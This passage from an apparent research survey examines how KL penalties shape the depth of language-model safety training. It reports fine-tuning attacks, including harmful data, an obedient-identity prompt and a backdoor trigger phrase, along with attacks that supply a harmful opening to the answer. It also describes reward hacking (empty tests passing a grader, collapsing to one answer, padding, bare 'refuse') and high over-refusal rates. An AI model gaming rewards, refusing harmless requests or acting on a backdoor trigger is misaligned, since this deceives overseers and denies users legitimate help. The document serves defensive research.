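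The per-token KL divergence from the base model became much higher at later positions of harmful answers. Performance on ordinary instructions fell slightly. The win rate in AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, went from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues give no margin of error, so part of the drop could be noise. They also used a strong anchor, and recovery training without one might lower the win rate more. The win rate on ordinary instructions doesn't measure whether the model refuses more harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, or whether its answers have become less varied. Reward hacking was not a risk because the training used no reward.

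### Sampling the outputs that training rarely sees

Recovery examples depend on someone supplying the harmful answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that searches for bad outputs automatically. This addresses the shortage of bad samples to learn from, which grows as reinforcement learning improves a model.

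RePULSe defines a second distribution that tilts the current model towards low rewards:

$$\sigma(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\, e^{-k\,r(x,y)}$$

Here k is a positive constant. Suppose the current model produces a bad output once in 10,000 attempts, and that output's reward is 5 points lower than every other output's. With k = 2, the bad output makes up about 69% of the tilted distribution. Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to approximate it and reweight its samples to correct for the mismatch. They train the second model with the direction of KL divergence that penalizes it for missing any kind of bad output. The main model then trains on its usual reward plus an extra term that lowers the probability of the sampled bad outputs.

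A KL penalty barely counteracts this extra term, because removing outputs that make up 1% of the reference model's responses adds only about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence. Developers can therefore suppress rare outputs much further without lowering β.

In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods cut that probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it to a much smaller final value. Average reward was almost identical across the methods. Every method got the same number of samples, but RePULSe needs two sets per update, so it made half as many updates.

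In a repeat of the experiment with a KL penalty in the reward, RePULSe again gave a better combination of average return and bad-output probability than the baselines trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. This is good evidence that rare bad outputs persist more because of a missing training signal than because of the penalty.

It is weaker evidence about deep safety, since a two-token output has almost no depth. On longer outputs, the extra term might mostly reinforce the opening, because tokens the model already considers likely receive much weaker gradients, as in supervised training. The model could then produce far fewer harmful answers on its own but still continue one that an attacker has started.

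### Safe reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering can produce harmful material in their reasoning even when they refuse in the final answer, so their safety training has to reach hundreds or thousands of tokens into the output. Sun and colleagues trained three small reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and then DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. After brief supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples, they used GRPO with four rewards assigned by GPT-4o. The models were rewarded for explicitly assessing safety in their reasoning, avoiding harmful content, giving answers that agreed with their reasoning, and offering useful advice alongside a refusal.

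Training kept a KL penalty throughout, with a coefficient β of 0.001 for the small models and 0.01 for the largest. On a benchmark that scores the reasoning itself, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, compared with only 27.3% under GRPO with a single safety score. DeepSeek-R1's share rose from 38.0% to 73.0% with the tenfold larger β. The two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of β, but neither penalty confined the change to the first few tokens.

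The trained models stayed close to their starting points on general prompts but diverged from them throughout responses to safety prompts. Some of that divergence probably reflects the new format, in which the model assesses the request, identifies the risk and justifies a refusal before redirecting the user. The tested attacks all rephrase the request or add a suffix to it, and none supplies the start of the answer, so the results show that safe behaviour extends through the reasoning but not that the model recovers after a harmful prefix.

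Capability held up well on average across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.9 to 47.4, the 7-billion one's fell from 65.5 to 64.8, and the 14-billion one's rose from 73.4 to 73.8. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more on one programming test, where it solved 33.7% of 166 problems instead of 39.8%. Sun and colleagues had mixed reasoning problems into the training, which works as another kind of anchor. Without these problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about 12 fewer of 500 mathematics problems and 6 fewer programming problems, and it was no safer overall.

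### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* starts from the premise that a short opening largely determines the rest of a response, and tries to make that opening more reliable. The model writes one line assessing the user's intent and one line deciding whether to comply or refuse, then replies. The paper trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. One version of the reward checks whether the decision is correct, given that the conversation is already known to be harmful or benign. Another uses a classifier to judge the reply and also allows the model to redirect the user safely.

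On five sets of such attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for the Llama model with the decision reward, and from 46.1% to 93.4% for the Qwen model. With the same training data, the best competing methods reached 86.3% for Llama and 85.7% for Qwen. Instructing the untrained models to use the format raised the share to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen, so training accounts for most of Llama's gain but slightly less than half of Qwen's.

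This method moves most of the divergence caused by training to the text before the decision, which might leave safety in the reply as shallow as before. To test this, the researchers forced each model to decide on refusal and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model stayed safe after short prefixes and gradually became less safe as they grew longer, but the trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one at longer prefixes. When the researchers forced the models to decide on compliance instead, every trained model still replied safely far more often than its untrained counterpart. Training the decision can make later tokens safer too, but the size of the effect depends on the model. The researchers did not design the method to defend against attackers who can write part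 of the answer.

The average score on six tests of general capability changed by less than one point. However, the researchers ran those tests as plain text completion, without the chat format or the instruction to assess requests, so the tests would miss losses that appear only in conversation. On a benchmark of conversation quality scored out of 10, the Llama model's score fell from 6.2 to 5.9 with the decision reward and to 5.2 with the classifier. The Qwen model's score rose from 6.1 to 7.4 and 7.0, respectively, but the format instruction alone had already raised it to more than 7.

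### Adjusting answers without retraining

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts each answer as the model produces it. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Its method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), tries to sample from that distribution directly. SEA represents a draft answer by its logits at every position, then repeatedly moves them along the gradient of the reference model's log-probability plus the scaled reward, with some random noise added.

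Because SEA adjusts every position at once, it can revise an opening based on what follows, which a model writing one token at a time cannot do. Yuan and colleagues argue that this lets the model recover from a harmful start, and report tests that support this. SEA aims at the same optimum as ordinary RLHF, so the argument for it doesn't depend on a smaller β. However, the defender must control how the model generates text, and someone who has downloaded an open model can leave SEA out. It would therefore mainly help on a hosted service that lets users supply the start of an answer.

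Among the baselines in this work, best-of-64 sampling did not lower the rate of harmful answers compared with best-of-32, even though it gave a higher average reward. On 520 harmful requests, the reward was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for all three Llama base models. The rate of harmful answers rose from 43.7% to 43.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model, stayed at 28.3% for the 3-billion one, and rose from 8.7% to 8.9% for the 8-billion one. Going from best-of-32 to best-of-64 also raises the upper limit on KL divergence from 2.5 to 3.2 nats. Yuan and colleagues report that SEA outperformed all of its baselines, with a relative improvement of up to 77.5% over the next best.

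SEA's gradient search could also find errors in the reward model that ordinary sampling would miss. The reference model's log-probability penalizes unlikely text, but the method stops after a fixed number of steps, usually before its samples have reached the target distribution. The average reward that Yuan and colleagues report comes from the same reward model that guides the search, so the separate harmfulness judgements are better evidence. However, those judgements cover only harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

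### Over-refusal as reward overoptimization

Over-refusal means rejecting harmless requests. Overoptimizing a reward for harmlessness most naturally leads to over-refusal, because a refusal almost never counts as harmful. The proxy reward keeps rising while the assistant becomes less useful.

The exact solution shows how the KL penalty limits this. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the reward model mistakenly assigns a harm score of 0.2 to a helpful answer and zero to a refusal. If the reference model refuses this question 1% of the time, the optimal model refuses it 7% of the time at β = 0.1, 36% at β = 0.05 and 99.6% at β = 0.02. Loosening the penalty to deepen safety could therefore cause many more needless refusals, and the model would probably still not learn to recover from harmful openings.

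Sun and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model for over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests. The table compares this model with its starting model and with three other safety-training methods for reasoning models. It shows false refusals averaged over the three harmless sets and safe responses averaged over two sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

| Model | False refusals (%) | Safe responses (%) |
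|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², no training against over-refusal | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with training against over-refusal | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Without a specific remedy for false refusals, safety training raised them tenfold. The safety results in Sun and colleagues' main comparison match this version of the model, so their headline scores come with a false-refusal rate of nearly one in two. Its KL divergence on general prompts was presumably low, which would show that a model can stay close to its starting point on mathematics and programming while changing drastically on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

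The fix was to add harmless requests of that kind and reward the model for recognizing them as harmless and answering well. This more than halved false refusals but lowered safety by about three points. The model still falsely refused almost five times as often as the starting model. On the test portion of the dataset that supplied the extra training requests, it refused 39% of harmless prompts.

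The *ShallowDefend* experiments show a similar trade-off. The table gives the average share of safe replies to multi-turn attacks and the false-refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and XSB. The "format only" rows give results for the untrained model with the two-label instruction.

| Model | Version | Safe replies (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | XSB refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
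| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format only | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decision reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier reward | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Decision reward | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Classifier reward | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

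The paper describes this cost as modest, but the Qwen model with the decision reward refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests, up from fewer than one in six originally. Asking the model for an assessment and a decision accounts for about half of that increase alone.

Half of the training conversations were harmless, and refusing them earned no reward, so seeking more reward doesn't fully explain these false refusals. The model seems to have learned a cruder rule than the developers intended, one that worked on the training conversations but failed on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding more harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly. Sun and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, which suggests the kind of harmless data matters more than the amount.

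The developers also found two clear cases of reward hacking. When the reward checked only the decision, a model could get the full reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else. When the limit on length covered the whole conversation, the model padded its replies to the easy early messages until no room remained for the difficult ones. They fixed the first by requiring a reply and the second by limiting the length of each turn. The KL penalty was too weak to make up for these flaws in the reward. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a strategy that required 10 nats of divergence would lose only 0.01 points on a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

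Other safety training can also cause over-refusal. In the same experiments, ordinary DPO training on safe and unsafe replies raised the Qwen model's XSTest refusals to 26.0%, almost the same increase as with the decision reward, but average safety was lower, at 80.2%. DPO led to fewer false refusals on XSB, 39.4% against 56.8% with the decision reward. Several kinds of safety training make models more cautious, and these studies do not separate the effect of depth from that of stricter training overall. Neither Sun and colleagues' benchmarks nor those used for ShallowDefend measure variety, so they cannot show whether training also made the models' replies less varied.

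## Penalizing divergence more at some tokens than at others

Most of the training runs described so far applied the same penalty rate, per nat of divergence, at every token. If deep safety needs large changes at only some positions, developers could lower the rate there and keep it high elsewhere. Several recent methods vary the rate by token, but they differ in which tokens they penalize less. The best evidence comes from methods that preserve existing safety without deepening it.

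### One coefficient per position

A token-selective penalty gives each position t its own coefficient β_t. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \sum_t \beta_t\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

and the best choice of the next token z at position t has a familiar form:

$$\pi^*(z|x,y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|x,y_{<t})\,\exp\left(\frac{V(x,y_{<t},z)}{\beta_t}\right)$$

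V is the highest penalized reward the model can still expect after writing z, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. If every β_t is the same, multiplying these token probabilities gives the earlier solution for whole responses.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reference model independently picks a good word 10% of the time at each. The response earns a reward of 1 if it contains at least one good word, which happens 19% of the time under the reference model. The table shows the optimal model for three settings, with KL divergence averaged over the model's own responses.

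| β at token 1 | β at token 2 | KL at token 1 (nats) | KL at token 2 (nats) | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.96 | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.00 | almost 100% |

When β is the same at both tokens, the model changes both. Lowering β at the second token makes the model almost stop changing the first, because it can get the same reward with a smaller penalty by changing the second. Lowering β at the first token has the opposite effect.

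Penalizing divergence more at some tokens than at others protects variety less well. Under a single β, two responses with equal reward keep the same relative odds they had under the reference model. In the example, the reference model gets its first good word at token 1 slightly more often than at token 2 (10% against 9%), and the ratio is the same in the first row of the table. In the second row, a first good word at token 2 is nearly six times as common as one at token 1, although both earn the same reward.

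### Which tokens to loosen

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) propose loosening the penalty at tokens that contribute most to people's preference for an answer. They estimate a token's contribution from its implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model. A large implicit reward can also be noise, especially where the reference model was unsure what to write next. They show that, if the noise is independent across tokens, the most reliable weighting is proportional to the size of the implicit reward divided by its noise variance. Of two tokens with the same implicit reward, one with a quarter of the variance gets four times the weight.

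Se-DPO trains a small network to set this credit from the implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty. It recalculates the credit throughout training because the important tokens change. In one run, only 33.6% of the tokens that were in the top fifth by credit early in training were still in it at the end.

Se-DPO had mixed results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one of two reward models, it won 50.6% of comparisons in AlpacaEval 2 and 43.3% in Arena-Hard, compared with 40.8% and 36.2% for ordinary DPO. But it scored 6.9 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while DPO scored 8.2 and the model scored 7.9 before training. This pattern could be a sign of overoptimization, though a smaller model improved on all three tests.

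In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the reverse rule. Their method, AttentionPO, prompts the reference model to choose the better of two answers and records how much attention the model gives each token when it makes that choice. Tokens that receive more attention get a tighter penalty. They argue that these tokens dominate the reward, so training is most likely to overoptimize them.

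The two methods have opposite explanations but almost the same loss. Each takes the DPO loss and multiplies the log-probability ratios of important tokens by a larger weight. Solving the per-token optimum for the reward shows that a token's weight should be proportional to β_t, so a larger weight means a tighter penalty, as Huang and colleagues describe. Se-DPO's derivation includes the same formula for the reward, but its loss weights each token by β/β_t instead. By that formula, Se-DPO tightens the penalty where it is meant to loosen it.

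A larger weight also has two opposing effects. If one token has three times the weight of another, the gradient pushes its log-probability three times as hard, but one nat of movement there also counts as much as three nats at the other token, so a smaller move can account for the same preference. We therefore can't tell from the rule's name which tokens will end up further from the reference model. The benchmarks don't settle the disagreement either, because they measure answer quality, not how far training has overoptimized particular tokens.

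A rule that identifies important tokens in ordinary answers may miss the ones that matter for safety. The tokens AttentionPO weighted most heavily were mainly words such as "Yes", "True" and "doesn't". Huang and colleagues reset the first token of each response to an average weight, partly because attention tends to concentrate there whatever the token is, and partly because they found that responses usually opened with unimportant stock phrases. But in a refusal, the opening stock phrase largely determines whether the answer is safe.

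For reasoning models, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty on essential tokens and drops it on redundant ones. It marks stretches of a response as essential when their tokens' log-probabilities are unusually high compared with the response's average. In one reasoning trace, an early "Wait" scored above average and led to a useful correction. A later "Wait" scored far below average and led the model to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which wasted about 700 tokens.

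The method drops the penalty only when a token is redundant and the response has exceeded its length budget. It then adds a term that lowers the probability of that token. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average response shrank from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, while average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks went from 61.9% to 62.7%. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, shortened its responses from 4,741 to 1,698 tokens but lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Because the method makes both changes at once, we can't tell from these results how much dropping the penalty contributed.

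Zeng and colleagues' definition of redundancy would be a poor guide for deep safety. To break off a harmful answer, a model has to write something unlikely given the text so far, so the first token of its recovery would probably count as redundant.

The choice between these conflicting rules depends on how much developers trust the reward at a given token. Lowering β_t magnifies the true and mistaken parts of the reward at that position equally, so it makes sense to loosen the penalty on the most important tokens if the reward is accurate there and to tighten it otherwise.

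### Protecting the opening of a response

Qi and colleagues designed a token-selective penalty for a different problem. Companies that let customers fine-tune an aligned model on their own data risk losing its safety training, and the damage is greatest in the first few tokens. They therefore proposed replacing the ordinary supervised loss with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

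where D is the customer's data, σ is the logistic function and π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning. They show that the loss can come from a reinforcement-learning objective with a separate KL coefficient at each position, so β_t again sets how strongly the model is held in place.

The gradient at each token equals the gradient of ordinary supervised training multiplied by 2σ(−β_t d), where d is the increase in the token's log-probability over the aligned model. This multiplier is 1 when d = 0 and shrinks as d grows. At d = 2 nats, it is 0.90 for β_t = 0.1, 0.54 for β_t = 0.5 and 0.04 for β_t = 2.

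Suppose the aligned model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular compliant word at some point in a reply to a dangerous request. With β_t = 2, the multiplier on the training gradient falls to 0.1 once training raises that chance to about four in a million. With β_t = 0.5, it falls to 0.1 at about 360 in a million. With β_t = 0.1, it is still about 0.4 when the word is almost certain.

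Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 afterwards. They tested three fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first trained it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the second taught it to see itself as a completely obedient agent, and the third was a backdoor that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. They also fine-tuned it on the harmless tasks of summarizing conversations, writing database queries and solving GSM8K problems.

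The table compares this selective schedule with ordinary fine-tuning and with the same loss at a uniform β. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful answers after each attack (for the backdoor attack, when the request contains the trigger phrase), so lower is better. The last three rows give scores on the harmless tasks, so higher is better.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary | Selective β | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
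|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Obedient identity | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 41.6 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
| Backdoor | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 1.4 |
| Summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| Database queries | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

A uniform β of 2 gave the safest model, but its mathematics score fell far below its starting point. A uniform β of 0.5 was less safe than the selective schedule against all three attacks and also worse at mathematics. These comparisons are good evidence that varying the penalty by position can work better than any of the uniform settings tested. The selective schedule still scored 4.3 points lower on GSM8K than ordinary fine-tuning, losing about a quarter of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. With the selective schedule,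 Google's Gemma model scored 63.6% on that task, against 63.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time, against 81.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The results also depend on a learning-rate warm-up. Since the multiplier begins at 1, the first few steps change the model as much as ordinary fine-tuning would, and can break its safety before the constraint takes hold. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without the warm-up, the harmful rate was 29.1% instead of 4.6% after training on harmful examples, and 69.6% instead of 8.1% after the identity attack. On harmless summaries, the warm-up alone gave most of the benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful rate to 23.4% without a warm-up and 3.8% with one, compared with 3.2% for the constrained method.

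This method preserves shallow safety without making it deeper. The penalty is strong only for the first five tokens, where it keeps the fine-tuned model close to a chat model that often gave a harmful answer once an attacker had supplied those tokens. From the sixth token on, the loss is nearly the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues present the method's success as further evidence that current safety depends on the first few tokens of a response.

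They also applied the constraint to the model they had trained to recover from harmful openings. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples made that model harmful 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model, so deeper safety gave some protection by itself. With the constraint and the warm-up, the rates were 5.2% and 4.6% respectively. Across all the attacks, combining the two methods did not consistently improve on the constraint alone.

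In these experiments a tighter penalty made models safer, whereas according to the argument for a trade-off, a tighter penalty keeps safety shallow. Both can be true because a penalty preserves whatever the reference model already does. Here the reference model already refuses, and fine-tuning could undo that.

### Protecting particular words

A penalty can also target particular tokens in the model's vocabulary. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared an aligned Qwen model with its base model on safe answers to harmful questions and listed the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Adding a constant to the scores of all 50 tokens cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate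 only to 41.5%, so the model depended on them much less than the first result might suggest.

Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty to fine-tuning that compares the model with its aligned version only on these 50 tokens and gives more weight to those that changed most during alignment. In their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks, GSM8K and sorting news articles by topic, and the percentage of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

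| Method | GSM8K accuracy | HarmBench after GSM8K | News accuracy | HarmBench after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' constraint | 56.0 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Qi and colleagues' constraint did much worse here than in their own experiments. It erased the whole gain in mathematics and still let most attacks succeed. The experiments used different models, shares of harmful data and training settings, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. At the least, a β schedule that works for one model may not work for another.

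PACT's biggest improvement came from changing the reference rather than from choosing which tokens to penalize. When the training data contains a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts each token after reading the harmful text so far, which weakens its tendency to refuse, so the reference model itself has shallow safety. Wang and colleagues therefore blended in a second set of predictions, which the aligned model makes from the answer so far without seeing the request. Their formula gives these predictions between 27% and 73% of the weight over the opening tokens, and less later on.

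On the news task, HarmBench attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the second view lowered it to 10.5%. A final adjustment that fades out the second view raised it to 13.5% but slightly improved accuracy. Keeping a model close to its aligned version after a harmful prefix therefore makes it only as safe as the aligned version is there.

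When the news task contained no harmful data, accuracy was slightly lower with PACT than with ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.3 points, and the HarmBench rate was 6.0% rather than 8.0%. The safety tests used harmful requests rather than supplied openings, so they do not measure recovery.

### Where reward is cheapest

The main danger of a token-selective penalty is that a model can exploit a flawed reward most easily at the tokens where the penalty is weaker. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem even with a uniform penalty, when they trained models on problems without known solutions. In this kind of training, a model answers the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one.

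For rewards based on agreement, Ye and colleagues argue in a lemma that a per-token KL penalty favours changing only the final answer. The penalty adds up over every token that moves away from the reference model, but the reward depends only on the few tokens of the answer. Suppose the reference model answers "1" to one problem in fifty. Always answering "1" gives a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, however long the reasoning before it. Shifting 1,000 reasoning tokens by an average of 0.05 nats each gives 50 nats. The proof compares these divergences only in general terms.

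This collapse happened in practice when a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to answer "1" to nearly everything. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about how often the correct answer was 1. Once every attempt gives the same answer, all of them earn the same reward, so training can no longer correct the model.

The reasoning is the same as in the budget argument for shallow safety, except that the decisive tokens come at the end of the response instead of the beginning. Whenever a few tokens determine the reward, the policy can raise it with the smallest KL penalty by changing only those tokens. A rule that loosens the penalty on tokens with a large implicit reward would make this worse. In the example, always answering "1" incurs a penalty of 0.39 points of reward at β = 0.1. If developers lowered β to 0.01 on the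 answer tokens alone, the penalty would fall to 0.04.

To fix this, Ye and colleagues mask the answer tokens, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts on them directly. The reward still depends on the final answer, but training uses it to update only the reasoning. The model can then increase its reward only by reasoning its way to the common answer. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 43.3%, close to the 43.9% of a model trained with the correct answers. Ordinary voting reached 41.4%, even at its best checkpoint before the collapse.

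A similar mask might make safety deeper. If safety training applied only to the tokens after the opening, a model that had not yet learned to refuse would still begin some answers harmfully. It could then earn more reward only by recovering, and training would include many such attempts. Whether this works would depend on how much training on the later tokens also changed the opening, since the same weights produce both.

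Where developers apply the penalty can also affect how well they can monitor a model. In June 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that a KL penalty did not stop models from learning to reward hack and made their written reasoning less faithful to what they did. This loss of faithfulness was smaller when the penalty applied only to the models' final outputs.

### Loosening the penalty only after harmful prefixes

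Deep safety would call for a penalty that is looser only after harmful prefixes, so β would have to depend on the response so far. A schedule based on position alone, such as a low β from the sixth token on, would loosen the penalty in the body of every answer, including harmless ones, and so weaken the protection against needless apologies and refusals. Making β depend on the response is simple when developers supply the harmful prefix themselves, but otherwise they would need a classifier to recognize one.

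Loosening the KL penalty after a harmful prefix would have almost no effect in ordinary training, which rarely reaches such prefixes. It could matter if developers started some training responses from harmful prefixes, because the model would otherwise incur the full penalty for changing its behaviour there. The size of the effect would depend on how often the reference model already recovers from these prefixes.

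Suppose recovery earns a reward of 1 and continuing harmfully earns nothing. If the reference model recovers once in a million times, the optimal model recovers 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05, so halving the coefficient only after harmful prefixes would make recovery almost certain there. However, Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided harmful answers 43% of the time even after forty supplied tokens. If the reference model recovers at that rate, the optimal model at β = 0.1 recovers more than 99.9% of the time, so there would be no reason to loosen the penalty.

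A looser penalty after harmful prefixes would also give the model more room to exploit a flawed reward there. If the reward depended only on the presence of a word such as "Sorry", the model could apologize and then continue with the harmful answer. Other failures, such as repetitive or garbled text, would matter less than usual after an attacker's prefix, as long as they didn't spread to ordinary conversations.

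None of the token-selective methods above tests this design. Qi and colleagues' recovery training comes closest, because it applies no penalty after harmful prefixes and anchors the model strongly on harmless instructions. But it uses sample refusals instead of a reward and does not vary the strength of the anchor, so it can't show how much divergence recovery requires or whether a model allowed that much divergence would exploit a reward. A direct test would start responses from harmful prefixes, vary β only after those prefixes, and measure both recovery and false refusals. If recovery were equally good at every β, the missing training signal would fully explain shallow safety in that model.

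## Context-specific penalties and guards other than KL

Most KL penalties, including token-selective ones, measure divergence on the same responses that receive the reward. Developers can also measure it on other prompts, penalize only movement towards one unwanted trait, or restrain reward hacking without a KL term. If one of these guards protected a model as well as the ordinary penalty but restricted it less, safety training could change the model more without losing protection. The evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking, traits that spread beyond the training context, and harmful answers to plain requests. None of these experiments tested recovery after a harmful prefix, so they provide only indirect evidence about deep safety.

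### Measuring KL under a different prompt

Behaviour that a model learns under one system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message) often appears under others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. It then accepted all harmful requests without a system prompt and 26.2% with one instructing it to refuse. The original model accepted none in either case. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour spread more widely when the training prompt produced hidden states (the model's internal activations) closer to those it produces with no system prompt. They infer that all prompts share a default persona, and that training near it changes the model's behaviour under all of them.

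Their method, persona-preserving regularization, applies the reward under one system prompt s and the KL penalty under none:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|s,x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; w\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

The weight w plays the role of β. The penalty doesn't directly restrict how the model answers under the training prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems, using a grader with a known flaw. The grader accepted any test function the model wrote that ran without an error, so an empty test earned the same 3 points as a correct solution. The system prompt during training described an expert Python programmer. The table gives averages over that prompt and three others, one of which explicitly forbade reward hacking.

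| Training | Correct solutions (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 0 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3 | 0 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 37.6 |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularization | 44.2 | 0.05 |

Without a penalty, the hacking rate was between 42% and 55% under each of the four prompts. With the new penalty, it was at most 0.2%. The ordinary KL penalty also eliminated hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Inoculation prompting, which trains the model under a prompt that explains the loophole and permits its use, only partly reduced hacking.

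Accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher with the new penalty than with the ordinary one, with standard deviations between runs of up to 4 points (six of the 150 test problems). Both penalties had a weight of 0.05. In a separate sweep of the new penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1, larger weights mainly lowered accuracy, so an ordinary penalty with a weight below 0.05 might also have kept more of the gain.

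It is surprising that such small weights stopped the hacking. The penalties more likely kept training from finding the exploit than outweighed its reward, and Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for their method. Suppose the original model exploits the flaw once in a million attempts. Always exploiting it would require 13.8 nats, which is a penalty of 0.69 points at a weight of 0.05 if the weight applies directly to reward points. A model that solves 40% of the problems would gain 1.8 points by earning full marks on the other 60%, so hacking would still increase its net reward. Zhao and colleagues' supervised experiments also support this explanation. When the training data itself demonstrated reward hacking, the penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the model still hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt.

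If so, the method should work best against exploits that the original model almost never tries. In the experiments with language-model judges, where KL weights of up to 0.1 failed to prevent hacking, the model could probably exploit the judge gradually through fairly ordinary answers, so there was no rare exploit to block.

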